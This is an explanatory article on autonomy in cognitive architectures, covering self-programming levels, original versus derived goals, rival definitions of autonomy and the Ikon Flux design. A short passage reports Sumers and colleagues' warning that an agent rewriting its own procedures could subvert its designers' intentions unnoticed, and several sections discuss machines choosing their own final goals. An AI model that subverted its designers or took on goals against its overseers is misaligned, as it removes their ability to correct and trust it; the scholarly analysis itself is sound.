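# Autonomy in cognitive architectures: self-programming and self-set goals

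## What a cognitive architecture, a goal and self-programming are

A cognitive architecture is a fixed overall design for a mind-like computer system that combines perception, memory, learning, reasoning and action, and serves many tasks rather than one. Researchers have worked on such designs for about fifty years, partly to model the human mind and partly to build generally capable machines. In most of these designs, people write the starting rules and supply the goals. A smaller group of designers has proposed systems that would write their own programs while running, and would manage or even create their own goals. The main designs of this kind are Ikon Flux and its successor AERA, NARS, and the Constructor. How independent such a system would be depends on what "program" and "goal" mean, and researchers use both words in more than one sense.

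### Cognitive architectures

In *Cognitive architectures*, Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009) define an agent's architecture as the parts that stay constant over time and across application domains. These are its short-term and long-term memories, the format in which those memories hold their contents, and the processes that use and alter the contents. The contents themselves are not part of the architecture, so an agent that learns the streets of a new city keeps the same architecture. They compare the architecture to a building's foundation, roof and rooms, and the contents to its furniture.

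A single-task program has no such division between knowledge and machinery, except by accident. Langley and colleagues consider the expert system, a program with specialist skill in one narrow area, close to the opposite of a cognitive architecture. A programmer who has a program that prepares tax returns and wants one that plans delivery routes would normally write a new program. With an architecture, the programmer would hope to keep the machinery and change the knowledge.

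The two best-known cognitive architectures are Soar and ACT-R. According to Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, Soar is mainly for building general AI agents with complex abilities, and ACT-R is mainly for modeling human behavior. Both store know-how as rules that pair a condition with an action. A thermostat, for example, could have the rule "if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace." Both can also add rules. When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it reaches what its designers call an impasse and sets a subgoal of resolving it. Once it succeeds, it stores a new rule that condenses the reasoning, so that a similar situation need not cause another impasse. ACT-R makes new rules by merging pairs that fire one after the other. But Laird states that learning cannot change the modules or the connections between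 them.

Not all researchers limit the term "architecture" to the part of a system that stays constant. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around three hundred architectures and surveyed 84 of them. They found that each started from its own premises, and that most surveys use the term loosely to mean a blueprint for intelligence. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, have since applied it to agents built around large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. This loose usage matters here mainly because of self-programming. If an architecture is by definition the part that stays constant, then a system that rewrites its own machinery is either changing its architecture, which Laird's description rules out, or has a smaller architecture than it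 seemed to have.

### Original, derived and final goals

In NARS, a reasoning system designed by the computer scientist Pei Wang, a goal is a statement that the system tries to make true, such as "the mug is on the desk". *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* (Wang, 2011) distinguishes original goals, which a designer or tutor gives the system, from derived goals, which the system produces by working backward from goals it already has. If P is a goal and the system believes that S leads to P, then S becomes a candidate goal. If that belief is wrong, achieving S may not bring about P. In the book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang applies this distinction to people and animals, treating their innate drives as original goals and all their other motives as derived.

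Philosophers more often classify goals by their role. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because reaching it helps achieve something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) relies on this distinction and treats intelligence as, roughly, instrumental skill in prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

A hungry student's drive to eat is an original goal. It is also a final goal, because she needs no further reason to satisfy it. Tired of canteen food, she works out that she would eat better if she learned to cook, so cooking becomes a derived goal and a purely instrumental one. Ten years later she spends her Sundays making pastry that she gives away. Cooking is now a final goal, but it is still derived, because she first adopted it in order to eat better. A goal can be both because "derived" describes how it arose and "final" describes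 its present role.

In a machine that has just started up, the two classifications coincide. An original goal doesn't derive from any other goal, so the system pursues it as if for its own sake, and everything it derives is a means. Whether the classifications can diverge later, as they did for the student, depends on the design. Once Soar resolves the impasse that gave rise to a subgoal, it immediately deletes that subgoal and any below it, so a subgoal cannot outlast its purpose. NARS does not tie a derived goal to its parent in this way.

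### A working definition of self-programming

Researchers in this field define "self-programming" more broadly, and much more tamely, than the phrase's suggestion of a machine editing its own source code. The definition comes from *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), an editorial by Kristinn Thórisson, Eric Nivel, Ricardo Sanz and Wang for a journal's special issue that they edited. Nivel had developed Ikon Flux, so the definition comes from people who had designs of their own for it to cover.

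At any moment the system has a finite and constant set A of primitive actions, which it can execute when certain conditions hold. An action may take inputs and produce outputs, and it has effects inside the system or in the world. A program is a structure of these actions. It may be a plan, a process under way, or a record of what the system did. Anything the system cannot execute at a given moment is data, though it may become executable later.

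Which actions count as primitive depends on the level at which one describes the system. For a robot's processor, the primitive actions are machine instructions. For its planner, "grip" may be a single action, even though it takes thousands of instructions to carry out. The set A therefore depends on the chosen level, and a claim that a system programs itself is incomplete until that level is specified.

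Self-programming is then a process that takes the set of actions and a goal g and returns a program p, composed of those actions, which the system expects to satisfy the goal:

(A, g) → p

In self-programming, the designers supply the principles for making programs, and the system works out the details at run time based on its experience. The system only has to expect a program to achieve the goal, so a program that fails still counts as self-programming if the system composed it for that goal.

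Wang's paper from the previous year describes the role of experience more formally. An ordinary program computes a function, R = F(S), so the same stimulus S always produces the same response R. In a self-programming system, the same S may later produce a different, and preferably better, R because the system has learned something in between. The system can do this without changing its source code. Wang accepts that a system could modify its source code, but thinks this is often not the most reliable or efficient method.

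### Three levels

Thórisson and colleagues distinguish three levels of self-programming by how deeply the process reaches into the system. A hypothetical office robot can illustrate all three. It has five primitive actions: step forward, turn left, turn right, grip and release. Someone gives it the goal of bringing a mug from the kitchen to a particular desk.

At level one, the system makes programs only from the actions in A. The robot strings together steps and turns, a grip, more steps and turns, and a release. No engineer wrote that sequence. Five actions yield 5¹⁰ sequences of length ten, or nearly ten million, and a trip to the kitchen takes more than ten actions. The robot cannot try every sequence, so it needs a principle for choosing which ones to consider. Suppose its designers told it to consider the shortest ones first.

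A level-two system can do all this and also create new primitives. If the kitchen door is shut, no ordering of the five actions will open it. The robot then experiments below the level of these actions, with the currents it sends to its motors, until it finds a pattern that makes its arm push the door. It adds "push" to A as a sixth action, which it can use in any program it composes from then on.

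At level three, a system can also change the principles that govern the other two levels. The shortest route to the kitchen runs through a corridor that fills with people at nine o'clock, and the robot's plans keep failing there. A level-three robot can replace its rule of considering short programs first with another, such as a preference for programs whose parts have worked at that time of day. It could also revise its rule for when to invent a new action. This kind of change affects every program the robot composes afterward, not just those involving the mug or the desk. Thórisson and colleagues call it meta-programming, and they say it may extend to some or all of the programs that the designers provided.

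Self-programming cannot extend to higher levels forever. Some program controls how the system makes new primitives, and some program controls how it revises principles, so the regress stops at some level, as the editorial concedes. A system that rewrites much of itself still does so under rules that it is not rewriting at that moment.

### What falls outside the definition

The definition covers much conventional AI. Thórisson and colleagues count Soar's learning of new rules as self-programming, along with genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards what to do in each situation. They exclude three related techniques for different reasons.

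Most machine learning does not count as self-programming because it adjusts a program without composing one. If the office robot learns to take corners slightly more slowly, a number inside an existing program has changed. This alters the program slightly, but no process has put actions together to reach a goal. The editors' example is C4.5, an algorithm that learns rules for sorting cases into classes. It produces a program of sorts, but one that cannot adapt to inputs outside the bounds set by its human programmer.

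Automatic programming generates a new, working program from a high-level specification, but that specification already contains everything the program will do. If an engineer writes out in full what a robot must achieve in each situation and a tool turns that into code, the tool is something like a compiler.

Purely reactive robots, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks made well known, respond directly to conditions around them. For example, a robot that turns left whenever it bumps into something may end up in the kitchen. It has no plan, although an onlooker could write down its path as if it were one. It is not self-programming because it keeps nothing from the trip that it could reuse as a program.

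Of these boundaries, the one with ordinary learning is the least secure. Goertzel, in *Self-Programming = Learning about Intelligence-Critical System Features*, imagines two systems with the same ten cognitive processes. In one of them the ten are built into the machinery. In the other they are content, loaded on top of a very simple operating layer. Now let both systems improve one of the ten in exactly the same way. By the usual way of speaking, one system has reprogrammed itself and the other has merely learned something. Goertzel concludes that the difference is a matter of degree and proposes to measure it, for a feature x of the system over a period T, as a product:

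self-programming(x; T) = amount of learning about(x; T) × intelligence-criticality(x; T)

A feature is "intelligence-critical" to the extent that changes in it help predict changes in the system's intelligence. By this measure, tuning a single number could count as self-programming if enough depended on it, which the 2012 definition rules out. LIRIS's *Self-programming*, a course page from a French computer science laboratory, is closer to the 2012 definition. There, a self-programming agent acquires executable code on its own and re-executes it appropriately, whereas a conventional learner feeds its data into a fixed program as parameters. Goertzel's example shows, without refuting either definition, that both need someone to decide beforehand which parts of a system are program and which are data, and that two competent engineers could decide differently about the same machine.

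### More ways to go wrong

Thórisson and colleagues favor self-programming, and expect that no one will reach human-level general intelligence by writing everything by hand. But they warn that a system that can program itself won't necessarily do better than a conventional one. On its own, the ability makes the system worse off, because "there are more ways in which its performance can go wrong." Without strong principles to guide the process, they think it quite possible that the system will reach its goals more slowly or less well. Each further level of self-programming makes the system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyze.

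If the office robot writes a bad level-one program, it spills one cup of coffee. A badly learned "push" will affect every later program that uses it, and a bad level-three principle impairs how the robot writes all its programs, including any meant to repair the damage. Goertzel notes that self-programming can lower a system's intelligence, and suggests that a system should learn to recognize its most critical parts and back itself up before changing them.

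Sumers and colleagues describe a second kind of danger in their account of language agents. Writing to the memory that holds an agent's procedures is much riskier than storing facts or experiences, they argue, because it can easily introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions. Subversion may be harder to notice than a bug, since the agent may be performing very well, while a bug makes it worse at what it is supposed to do.

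### Freedom over means and freedom over ends

In the formula (A, g) → p, the goal is an input. A system could reach all three levels, replace its planner and most of its original code, and still take every goal from its user. It would have great freedom in how it pursued those goals, but no say in what they were. Derived goals do not change this as long as they serve the goals they came from. A robot that gives itself the goal of opening the kitchen door has set a goal in the ordinary sense, but that goal is a step toward getting the mug, not a purpose of its own.

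A system has freedom over ends only if it has some part in settling its own final goals. The LIRIS page shows how hard it can be to tell whether a design allows this. Its agents have no predefined goal, but they are born liking some interactions with the world and disliking others, and these preferences influence the programs they go on learning indefinitely. Two agents that start with the same algorithm come to hunt their prey by different strategies because their experiences differ. One could say that such an agent finds its own ends, or equally that the designer fixed the ends by choosing the likes and dislikes, and the agent found only its own way of hunting. A system's place among the three levels shows only how far it can decide the way it reaches its goals, not whether it can come to have final goals that nobody gave it.

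## Rival definitions of an autonomous agent

Researchers disagree about whether a machine is autonomous if it writes all its own programs but takes every goal from its user, because they define autonomy differently. The word comes from the Greek for having one's own laws, which does not specify what those laws govern or whose laws the machine must be free of.

Much of the argument over cognitive architectures took place in one journal in 2012. Thórisson and Helgasson (2012), in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, compared nine architectures by their autonomy. Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), in a companion piece with the same title, gathered nine commentaries on the review and a reply to each. Three of the commentators, Cristiano Castelfranchi, Antonio Chella and Nikolaos Mavridis, wanted a different idea of autonomy from the review's. Another definition came into AI from biology.

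### Getting better in conditions nobody foresaw

People often call a machine autonomous if it runs without outside control. Thórisson and Helgasson think this definition is too broad. A washing machine meets it once someone has pressed the button, but is clearly automatic rather than autonomous. They suggest that the same might be true even of a car that drives itself from Boston to San Francisco.

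Their definition adds learning: an autonomous system performs tasks in an environment while both vary in unforeseen ways, and it learns and adapts automatically to perform better with respect to its high-level goals. When it meets a situation that resembles an earlier one, it changes its response according to what worked before. According to *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory*, Luc Steels, a researcher in AI and robotics, similarly held that an autonomous system must be automatic and must also be able to form and adapt its behavior while it operates. By this standard, most robots are only automatic, because they still depend on their designers' control.

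Some engineers define autonomy less strictly. Omicini (2018), in *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems*, quotes a US military roadmap for unmanned vehicles in which an automatic system follows a path set for it and corrects for small disturbances. An autonomous system chooses its own behavior to reach a goal that a human has set, and it may or may not learn. By this definition, a car that plans its own route to San Francisco is autonomous.

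Thórisson and Helgasson illustrate what they mean with a hypothetical exploration robot. Its owners can put it to work in virtually any environment without special preparation, and it can move between environments without serious trouble. These range from places where little changes, such as the surface of Mars or the Sahara, to much more changeable ones, such as the Amazon jungle or the deep ocean. The robot has sensors, actuators such as limbs or wheels, and a body that can withstand the conditions in all these places. Its makers have given it some general knowledge and some high-level exploration goals, but no knowledge of the particular mission. Neither they nor the robot know beforehand where it will go or how that place may change after it arrives. The mission is open-ended except for a time limit. Exploring means learning about its surroundings by watching and acting.

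When the robot arrives, it hardly knows how to operate there. It has a standing goal of survival and may face many threats. Some of its actuators will work better than others in this place, and it has to find out quickly which ones. Its energy and processing capacity are limited. Its time is also limited, because the mission will end and because it must respond to threats before they harm it. If a river is rising, for example, the robot may not have an hour to decide what to do. Unexpected events can force it to reassign all these resources at any moment.

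They use this predicament to work out what the robot's mind must contain. Its sensors deliver more data than it can process, so it needs some form of attention. To guide that attention, it must predict what will happen next. Trial and error is no use where mistakes are irreversible, so it must also reason about its predictions. It has to infer the causes it cannot observe directly, which means building models of its environment. Finally, it can examine and improve its own workings, perhaps even inventing better ways to learn.

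They draw four themes from the example, which are real-time operation, resource management, learning, and meta-learning, in which a system improves how it learns or controls its own workings. They accept that a system could be autonomous without meta-learning, but they expect meta-learning to make much higher levels of autonomy possible.

This definition can be tested by putting a system somewhere unfamiliar and checking later whether it has got better at what it is for. *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* objects to this whole way of talking because it makes "autonomous" a label for flexible behavior, without identifying anything inside the agent as the source of its autonomy. The robot example partly answers the objection, since it moves from behavior to the machinery that the behavior would need. But one could accept its account of what a successful explorer needs and still wonder whether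 "autonomous" is the right word for such an explorer.

Frank van der Velde, another commentator, found the example naive about cognition. He argued that no human would go to Mars without special preparation and that a city dweller alone in the Amazon would hardly survive. He added that a person would need about twenty years of development before even beginning to explore such places. Thórisson and Helgasson replied that the naivety was deliberate. They had invented the robot to bring out certain mental abilities and given it a sturdy body so it could learn on the job more safely than a human.

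### Independence from whom, and as to what

In his commentary, Castelfranchi welcomed the review's focus on autonomy but called its analysis of the concept its main weakness. In his view, autonomy is a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from something or someone in some particular matter. A teenager may be autonomous from her parents in what she wears but not in where she lives, so asking whether she is autonomous is incomplete without specifying from whom and in what.

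An agent can be autonomous, first, from its physical environment. Every agent responds to its surroundings, so the difficulty is explaining how they can affect its behavior without determining it. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, calls this the Descartes problem. His answer, as he put it in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), is that a goal stands between the stimulus and the response. The agent compares what it perceives with what it wants, and acts if the two don't match. For example, when two people hear the same rain, only the one who has washing on the line and wants to keep it dry runs outside.

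Autonomy from other agents is harder to achieve, because other agents may be trying to control this one. The 1995 paper separates executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy can achieve a given goal by itself. An agent with motivational autonomy, which Castelfranchi also calls goal autonomy, has goals of its own. In the commentary he describes such an agent as self-interested and guided by its own internal motives. A system that only executes orders, with some freedom about when and how, does not have motivational autonomy. The top level in the military roadmap, "fully autonomous", describes a system that receives its goals from humans and turns them into tasks. However well it does this, the system has only executive autonomy by Castelfranchi's definition.

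He treats autonomy in believing as a second dimension, alongside goal autonomy. An agent has it if it has independent sources of information, bases its beliefs on evidence, and can resist false information and bad suggestions. If an agent chooses its goals based on its beliefs and believes whatever it hears, anyone can control its goals by telling it the right lies.

The 1995 paper examines what would protect an agent from this kind of control while still letting it cooperate. Omicini lists the conditions under which an agent is fully socially autonomous. It has its own goals, which do not derive from another agent's will. It can decide between conflicting goals, whether they are its own or came from others. It adopts another agent's goal only by choosing it over the alternatives, and only if it sees this as a way of achieving some goal of its own. Nobody can alter its goals directly, so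 others can change them only by changing its beliefs. Nobody can change its beliefs automatically either, because accepting a belief is a kind of decision.

Castelfranchi calls this arrangement a double filter. Suppose a colleague asks Ana to work her Friday shift and promises to work one of Ana's Sundays in return. The first filter is whether Ana finds the promise credible, and the second is whether a free Sunday would serve anything she wants. The colleague could get past the second filter by paying Ana to take the shift, but she can't pay Ana to believe the promise. Castelfranchi calls this the "non-negotiability of beliefs", since promises and threats do not change what someone believes.

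It would be easy to read the self-interest condition as saying that autonomous agents are selfish. In his 2011 slides Castelfranchi denies this, and gives a definition of goal adoption that does not mention selfishness:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

In words, agent x adopts y's goal p if x comes to have p as a goal only because x believes y has it. The "R" marks the goal as relative to that belief, so x keeps the goal only as long as x thinks y has it. If Ana's colleague is free on Friday after all, Ana has no reason to turn up.

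The slides give three kinds of motive for adoption. One is exchange, as when Adam Smith's butcher supplies dinner out of regard for his own interest. Another is cooperation toward a goal that both agents share and neither can reach alone. The third is altruism, in which x wants y to have p without seeking any further advantage. Castelfranchi thinks altruism is rare but real. It seems to contradict the 1995 condition unless the altruist's own goal is for the other person to get what she wants, and on that reading the condition rules out much less than the term "self-interested" suggests. The condition still rules out the case that matters most for machines, in which a system carries out an order simply because its makers built it to do so. Such a system has not adopted the goal at all. The slides put goals written into the agent from outside under a separate heading, with the remark that these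 involve no real choice.

Thórisson and Helgasson did not take up the analysis. They said they weren't interested in defining autonomy as such, and that most people would agree the exploration robot is autonomous. To them, finer distinctions seemed "a bit over the top" while architectures were still so primitive. They added that one kind of autonomy in their review might correspond to goal autonomy, since it concerned independence from a system's designer or operator.

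That correspondence is doubtful. The robot's makers leave it to work out everything about the mission, but they gave it the goals of exploration and survival. It is independent of them in knowledge and planning, but nothing in the example makes it independent of them in purpose. One could reply that people count hunger as their own even though nature gave it to them. Castelfranchi's 2011 slides list evolved drives and engineered motives together as inborn or given goals. The 1995 conditions separate them, though, because the robot's goals derive from a designer's will, and evolution has no will.

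### A body that changes with its surroundings

Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, objected instead that the review never establishes when an agent could really be considered autonomous. He called its definition "a sort of smart shortcut". In his account, designers put rules of thumb into an agent and label them cognitive modules, which can produce amazing results without explaining what autonomy is.

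Chella himself requires an autonomous agent to be embodied, in a broad sense of the word. It must develop by interacting closely with its environment over a long time, so that what it is and does results from that history. Merely having a body is not enough, because even the most abstract program runs on a physical device. An elaborate body is not enough either, and Chella mentions the humanoid robots ASIMO and the Geminoid, whose designers hard-wired the rules that control them. He therefore proposes to call an agent autonomous if it is "strongly non Markovian" and if close contact with its environment over its working life can alter its inner structure, and perhaps its outer shape, in non-trivial ways.

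An agent is Markovian if its present state is enough to predict what it will do, without its earlier history. The first half of Chella's definition is weaker than it sounds, because almost any agent can be made Markovian on paper by counting its memories as part of its present state. The definition therefore depends mostly on its second half, which concerns non-trivial changes of structure. Storing a new fact in memory presumably does not count as such a change, but the commentary gives no test for what does.

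The examples are more persuasive than the definition. Some of the circuits that control an octopus's arm are in the arm itself, so the body does part of the work one might expect the brain to do. A starfish-shaped robot that Josh Bongard and colleagues described in 2006 starts without a model of its own body. It moves at random, records what its sensors report, and builds the model from the results. If it is damaged, it revises the model to fit its changed body. Another robot, Ecobot, finds insects and converts them into energy, so it has to think and act to keep running. Chella considers both self-modeling and finding energy suitable abilities for the exploration robot, though eating insects would be more useful in the Amazon than on Mars. By contrast, he says, the architectures in the review stay more or less the same whatever happens to them.

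Chella recognizes that living insects are a problem for this view. They do extremely well on embodiment, yet he doesn't consider them good candidates for autonomy, because they have no cognitive capabilities. So even a highly capable body in close contact with the world is not sufficient for autonomy, which also requires something mental.

Thórisson and Helgasson replied that embodiment was the least of their interests. They accepted that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its body, but saw no reason to think that intelligence needs a particular kind of body or environment. Chella had objected that there was no evidence that an agent living only in a virtual world would ever be really autonomous, and the two conceded only that no virtual world yet matched the complexity of the real one. They also pointed out that development depends on learning as well as on a body, and that their framework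 already included learning. Both sides want experience to change the agent, but they disagree about whether a body contributes something that better learning could not. The octopus and the starfish robot do not settle this, since each shows only that a body can help.

### An agent that keeps making itself

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had a more radical idea of what autonomy requires. They described living things as systems that continually produce their own components, and thought this explained how living things are autonomous. Omicini illustrates the idea with a single cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build its membrane, which holds the chemicals together and regulates what passes in and out. Without the membrane, the reactions could not continue. If the process stops, the components drift apart into the surroundings and the cell dies.

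An ordinary computer program is at the opposite extreme, because people outside it assign its inputs and judge its outputs by a task they set. A cell also has inputs and outputs, but its self-production regulates its exchanges with its environment. It is not self-sufficient, since it needs matter and energy from outside. Omicini's slides put this as "autonomy is not autarky", and use the biologist Bernd Rosslenbroich's distinction between two ways organisms can become more autonomous. Their interactive autonomy grows as the environment's direct influence on them shrinks, and their constitutive autonomy grows as their internal, self-maintaining functions become more stable and flexible.

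The constitutive view is attractive because it gives an agent a stake in what happens to it. Some conditions are good for a cell and others bad, whether or not anyone has given it a task. The view also counts many more things as autonomous than Chella does. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* attributes autonomous agency to living systems from the single cell up, so an insect qualifies, though Chella would exclude it.

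In AI, Froese and Ziemke invoked constitutive autonomy in their 2009 paper *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*. *Selected readings on self-programming*, a reading list from the online course IDEAL MOOC, recommends the paper as the best explanation of why autonomous sense-making requires self-programming. Sense-making is, roughly, an agent's capacity to find its surroundings meaningful from its own point of view. The reading list itself also claims that self-programming can achieve constitutive autonomy.

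Software has no metabolism, which is an obvious obstacle to constitutive autonomy. Georgeon and Riegler (2019), in *CASH only*, avoid this obstacle by defining it as an entity's capacity to keep developing its individual constitution and its coupling with its environment. This definition does not require chemistry. A computing entity can develop its constitution by acquiring new computational processes, provided that these come from its own experience.

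They call the mechanism motorsensory self-programming. The entity acquires new processes as series of interaction patterns, which it can learn through experience, simulate internally and enact in its environment. For example, a small wheeled robot in a walled pen can roll forward or turn, and it feels a bump when it hits something. Its basic experiences are interactions that each join an action to its result, such as "roll forward freely" or "roll forward and bump". After enough collisions, the robot has experienced a bump, then a turn, then free rolling many times, and it stores "turn, then roll freely" as a single pattern. The next time it hits a wall, it can simulate this pattern internally and compare it with others before it moves. If it chooses the pattern, it enacts the entire sequence.

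The part of the robot that selects its behavior used to choose between rolling and turning, and can now choose to go around. From its viewpoint, the pen has changed from a place where rolling forward sometimes fails to one containing obstacles that the robot can get past. Georgeon and Riegler call this an evolution of the cognitive coupling between the behavior-selection mechanism and the environment as it appears from that mechanism's viewpoint. They suggest that constitutive autonomy of this kind could lead to genuine agency.

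The mechanism fits the earlier definition of self-programming only loosely, because that definition starts from a goal and the robot in the pen can acquire a pattern before having any use for it. In that respect, the approach depends less on goals that other people supply.

Georgeon and Riegler's account also departs somewhat from the example of the cell, which must keep remaking itself to exist. Their robot doesn't fall apart if it stops learning, and someone can switch it off for a year and restart it with every pattern intact. Someone who holds the biological view could therefore accept the mechanism as an account of learning but deny that it has anything to do with constitution. Georgeon and Riegler's best answer is probably that the constitution in question is the robot's repertoire of behavior, not its hardware, and that this repertoire does come from the robot's own history. Nivel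 and Thórisson's structural autonomy, in which a system rebuilds even its motivations as its structure changes, is a related idea.

### Autonomy in company

Mavridis accepted most of the review's picture but objected to one part. He read the exploration robot as an ideal with three requirements: it copes with many environments, needs only high-level goals, and operates in isolation. He wanted to keep the first two. Taken to its limit, the third describes a machine that could keep working in a universe with no other intelligent beings. He doubted that anyone needed such a machine outside places like outer space, where there is no life and communication is difficult.

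For Mavridis, what matters is effective intelligence, the capacity to act successfully toward goals one has selected oneself. Humans owe much of theirs to one another, because they work in teams, imitate, teach, and learn through writing what earlier generations discovered. Children who grow up in isolation lack much of it. He argues that a machine should therefore be able to use other agents as well as physical objects. If it lacks a camera, a person nearby can look on its behalf, and if its processor is too slow, it can borrow computing power over a network. As a case in which people did the looking, he cites the DARPA Network Challenge of 2009, a contest to find ten red balloons. He would have the system treat the sensors and processors it reaches through the network as if they were part of its own body, and live in a sustainable symbiosis with the other intelligent beings around it instead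 of in isolation.

Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that, on the relational view, acting within a group or organization can increase an agent's autonomy as well as limit it. The agent depends on those who help it, but the group also provides powers and resources. A surgeon who joins a hospital, for example, has to follow its rota but can perform operations there that she could never perform at home. Omicini goes further and holds that autonomy has no meaning for an individual in isolation, so it would make no sense to ask whether a lone robot on Mars is autonomous. Castelfranchi's view is less strict, because it allows an agent to be autonomous from its physical environment too.

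Thórisson and Helgasson answered that Mavridis had extended their view rather than contradicted it. They regard social interaction as one of many domains in which a general system might have to operate, not as fundamental to intelligence. They said that searching the internet is not fundamentally different from a robot turning its head, because in both cases the system uses a skill to seek out information. A robot with borrowed processors still has to act in time, manage its resources and learn.

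They did keep self-sufficiency in one sense. They wrote that a fully autonomous system should make its own goals and decide case by case whether to accept goals that others offer. This is close to Castelfranchi's condition that an agent adopts other agents' goals only by choice, and it shows that his distinctions were more necessary than they had told him. The distinctions also resolve much of the dispute with Mavridis. A robot can depend on other agents for eyes and computing power, as he recommends, and still choose its goals independently of them. However, those who lend it eyes can take them back.

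### A thermostat, a self-driving car and the exploration robot

The differences between the five views are clearest when all are applied to the same machines. The thermostat here is an ordinary one with a dial. The car's maker trained its software beforehand. The car handles traffic well, uses live maps and road reports, and goes where its passenger tells it to, but it does not learn from its own trips. The exploration robot is the one Thórisson and Helgasson describe.

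| What autonomy requires | Thermostat | Self-driving car | Exploration robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that improves performance in unforeseen conditions | No | No | Yes |
| Goals of its own | No | No, though it has executive autonomy | Only if engineered motives count as its own |
| A structure that changes through contact with its surroundings | No | No | Yes, if learning alters its structure |
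| Continued development of its own constitution | No | No | Yes, if its new programs come from its own interactions |
| Working well with other agents | No | To a fair extent | Nothing in the example provides for it |

The thermostat fails all of these definitions, but it partly meets one of Castelfranchi's requirements. In a 68-degree room, it turns the furnace on if set to 70 and leaves it off if set to 65, so its response depends on an internal standard as well as on the room. It has no independence from other agents. Anyone can change its goal by turning the dial, or its belief by holding a lit match under the sensor, and it has no filter against either.

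The car fails the first test only because it doesn't learn. If its maker collected recordings from every car on the road and sent out better software each month, the cars would improve with experience, but the learning would happen at the company. It would be more natural to say that the company and its cars together form a system that adapts. On the relational view, the car is autonomous from its passenger in steering and braking. It even has a little autonomy in its beliefs, since a passenger can't convince it that the road is clear when its sensors have detected a cyclist. It has no autonomy in choosing the destination. Under the military roadmap's definition, the car would be autonomous without qualification.

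Two of the verdicts on the robot depend on how one describes its learning. Chella could call it autonomous if a year in the jungle has altered its structure, but would presumably say it has stayed the same if the year has only filled its memory. Georgeon and Riegler would similarly ask whether it had acquired new processes or only new data. Engineers can classify the same change either way, as Goertzel's example of the ten cognitive processes showed. The learning-based definition avoids this difficulty because it requires only that the robot perform better than before.

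The last row of the table ranks the car ahead of the robot, the reverse of the first row. Mars is a weak example of this, since Mavridis makes an exception for outer space. The exception does not cover the Amazon, where local people know which plants are poisonous and when the river rises. A robot that worked all this out alone would be slower than one that could ask them.

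## The view that a system should write its own programs

In *Self-Programming: Operationalizing Autonomy*, Nivel and Thórisson (2009) identify autonomy with the process by which a machine keeps writing and revising the programs it consists of. They thought the idea of autonomy had done little for engineering because it lacked a definition that engineers could implement.

Nivel and Thórisson illustrate what was missing with a Mars rover. If an alien waved its tentacles in front of the cameras, observers on Earth would probably notice, but the rover would continue with its mission until engineers sent it new software. The rover they had in mind would look for new facts of any kind. Ideally, it could give itself the mission of investigating the tentacles and write the programs it needed, within the limits of its hardware, energy and time.

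### Behavioral and structural autonomy

Nivel and Thórisson call the existing rover behaviorally autonomous. Its designers wrote its goals, its behaviors and the categories it uses to describe its surroundings, and the rover only selects from these and tunes them. An operator has to keep conditions within the rover's specification, because outside it the rover may stop working properly.

A structurally autonomous machine rebuilds its motivations, goals and behaviors as its internal structure changes. If two rovers each start with ten ways of driving, the behaviorally autonomous one can learn which works best on sand, while the structurally autonomous one can write an eleventh and can also come to drive for a different purpose. Changing its purpose goes beyond even level-three self-programming, which need not affect a system's goals.

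### Operational and semantic closure

To explain how a machine could rebuild itself, they turn to Varela's account of living things as networks of processes that produce their own components. In their software version, the components are programs whose function is to write or modify other programs. The processes are the running of these programs, and the network consists of the links between programs that take one another as input. The computer's memory takes the place of physical space. Planning then amounts to writing a program, and learning amounts to modifying one so that it performs better.

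A system has operational closure if it maintains and extends its own programs, models and goals just by running them. Operational closure alone doesn't give the system direction, since a program that filled the memory with random variants of itself would also keep producing its own components. Semantic closure adds direction, because the system observes and controls its own rewriting using models that the rewriting has produced. Each round of rewriting therefore has to leave behind instructions for the next.

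The biology does not carry over completely. A cell that stops producing itself dies, but, as Nivel and Thórisson remark, "death is no threat to a computer." They therefore replace survival with success in a mission, such as discovering interesting facts on another planet. But somebody has to decide that a rover should look for interesting facts, whereas a cell needs to survive because it is a cell. Closure explains how a machine might keep rebuilding itself in pursuit of a purpose, but not where the purpose comes from.

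### How Ikon Flux works

Ikon Flux, begun in 1998, is a programming language and the software that runs it, called the executive. Engineers use it to build self-programming systems. Its designers chose to let these systems learn by experiment which rewrites of their own code work, because proving it in advance would require a complete formal description of the machine.

The memory of an Ikon Flux system holds three categories of code: programs, models and states. Programs sense and act on the world and the system's own code. Models describe those programs and the things in the world, including the system itself. Goals belong with the models because they give the models a context. States record the past, present and probable future of the world and the system, and they include all inputs and outputs.

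The system cannot start from nothing, so people write a bootstrap segment. This contains some categories for describing the world, some states and models, the original goals (which Nivel and Thórisson call drives), examples of behavior, and some skill in programming.

Ordinary programming languages suit human readers, but they are a poor medium for a system that writes its own programs. A program that examined another program's machine code in memory would have little chance of working out its purpose. Ikon Flux therefore builds everything from 64-byte fragments. Each program explicitly specifies which pattern it responds to and what it will produce, so other programs can read it as data.

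No main program decides what runs when. All programs run in parallel, and each waits for its pattern. The executive compares these patterns with every object in memory, even when the memory is spread over many computers. When it finds a match, the program either writes new objects or changes the control values of existing ones. There are three such values:

- Resilience controls how long an object lasts.
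- Intensity controls whether an object can serve as input to programs.
- Activation controls whether a program can respond to input.

A program can therefore silence another one without deleting it, or keep a doubtful one alive for a while in case it proves useful.

The executive also keeps a running record of the system's activity in the same memory. It adds one object when a function starts, to represent the process, and another when the function ends, to record the time taken, the resources used and the program responsible. Other programs can match patterns in this record just as they do in camera images, which is how the system can come to model itself.

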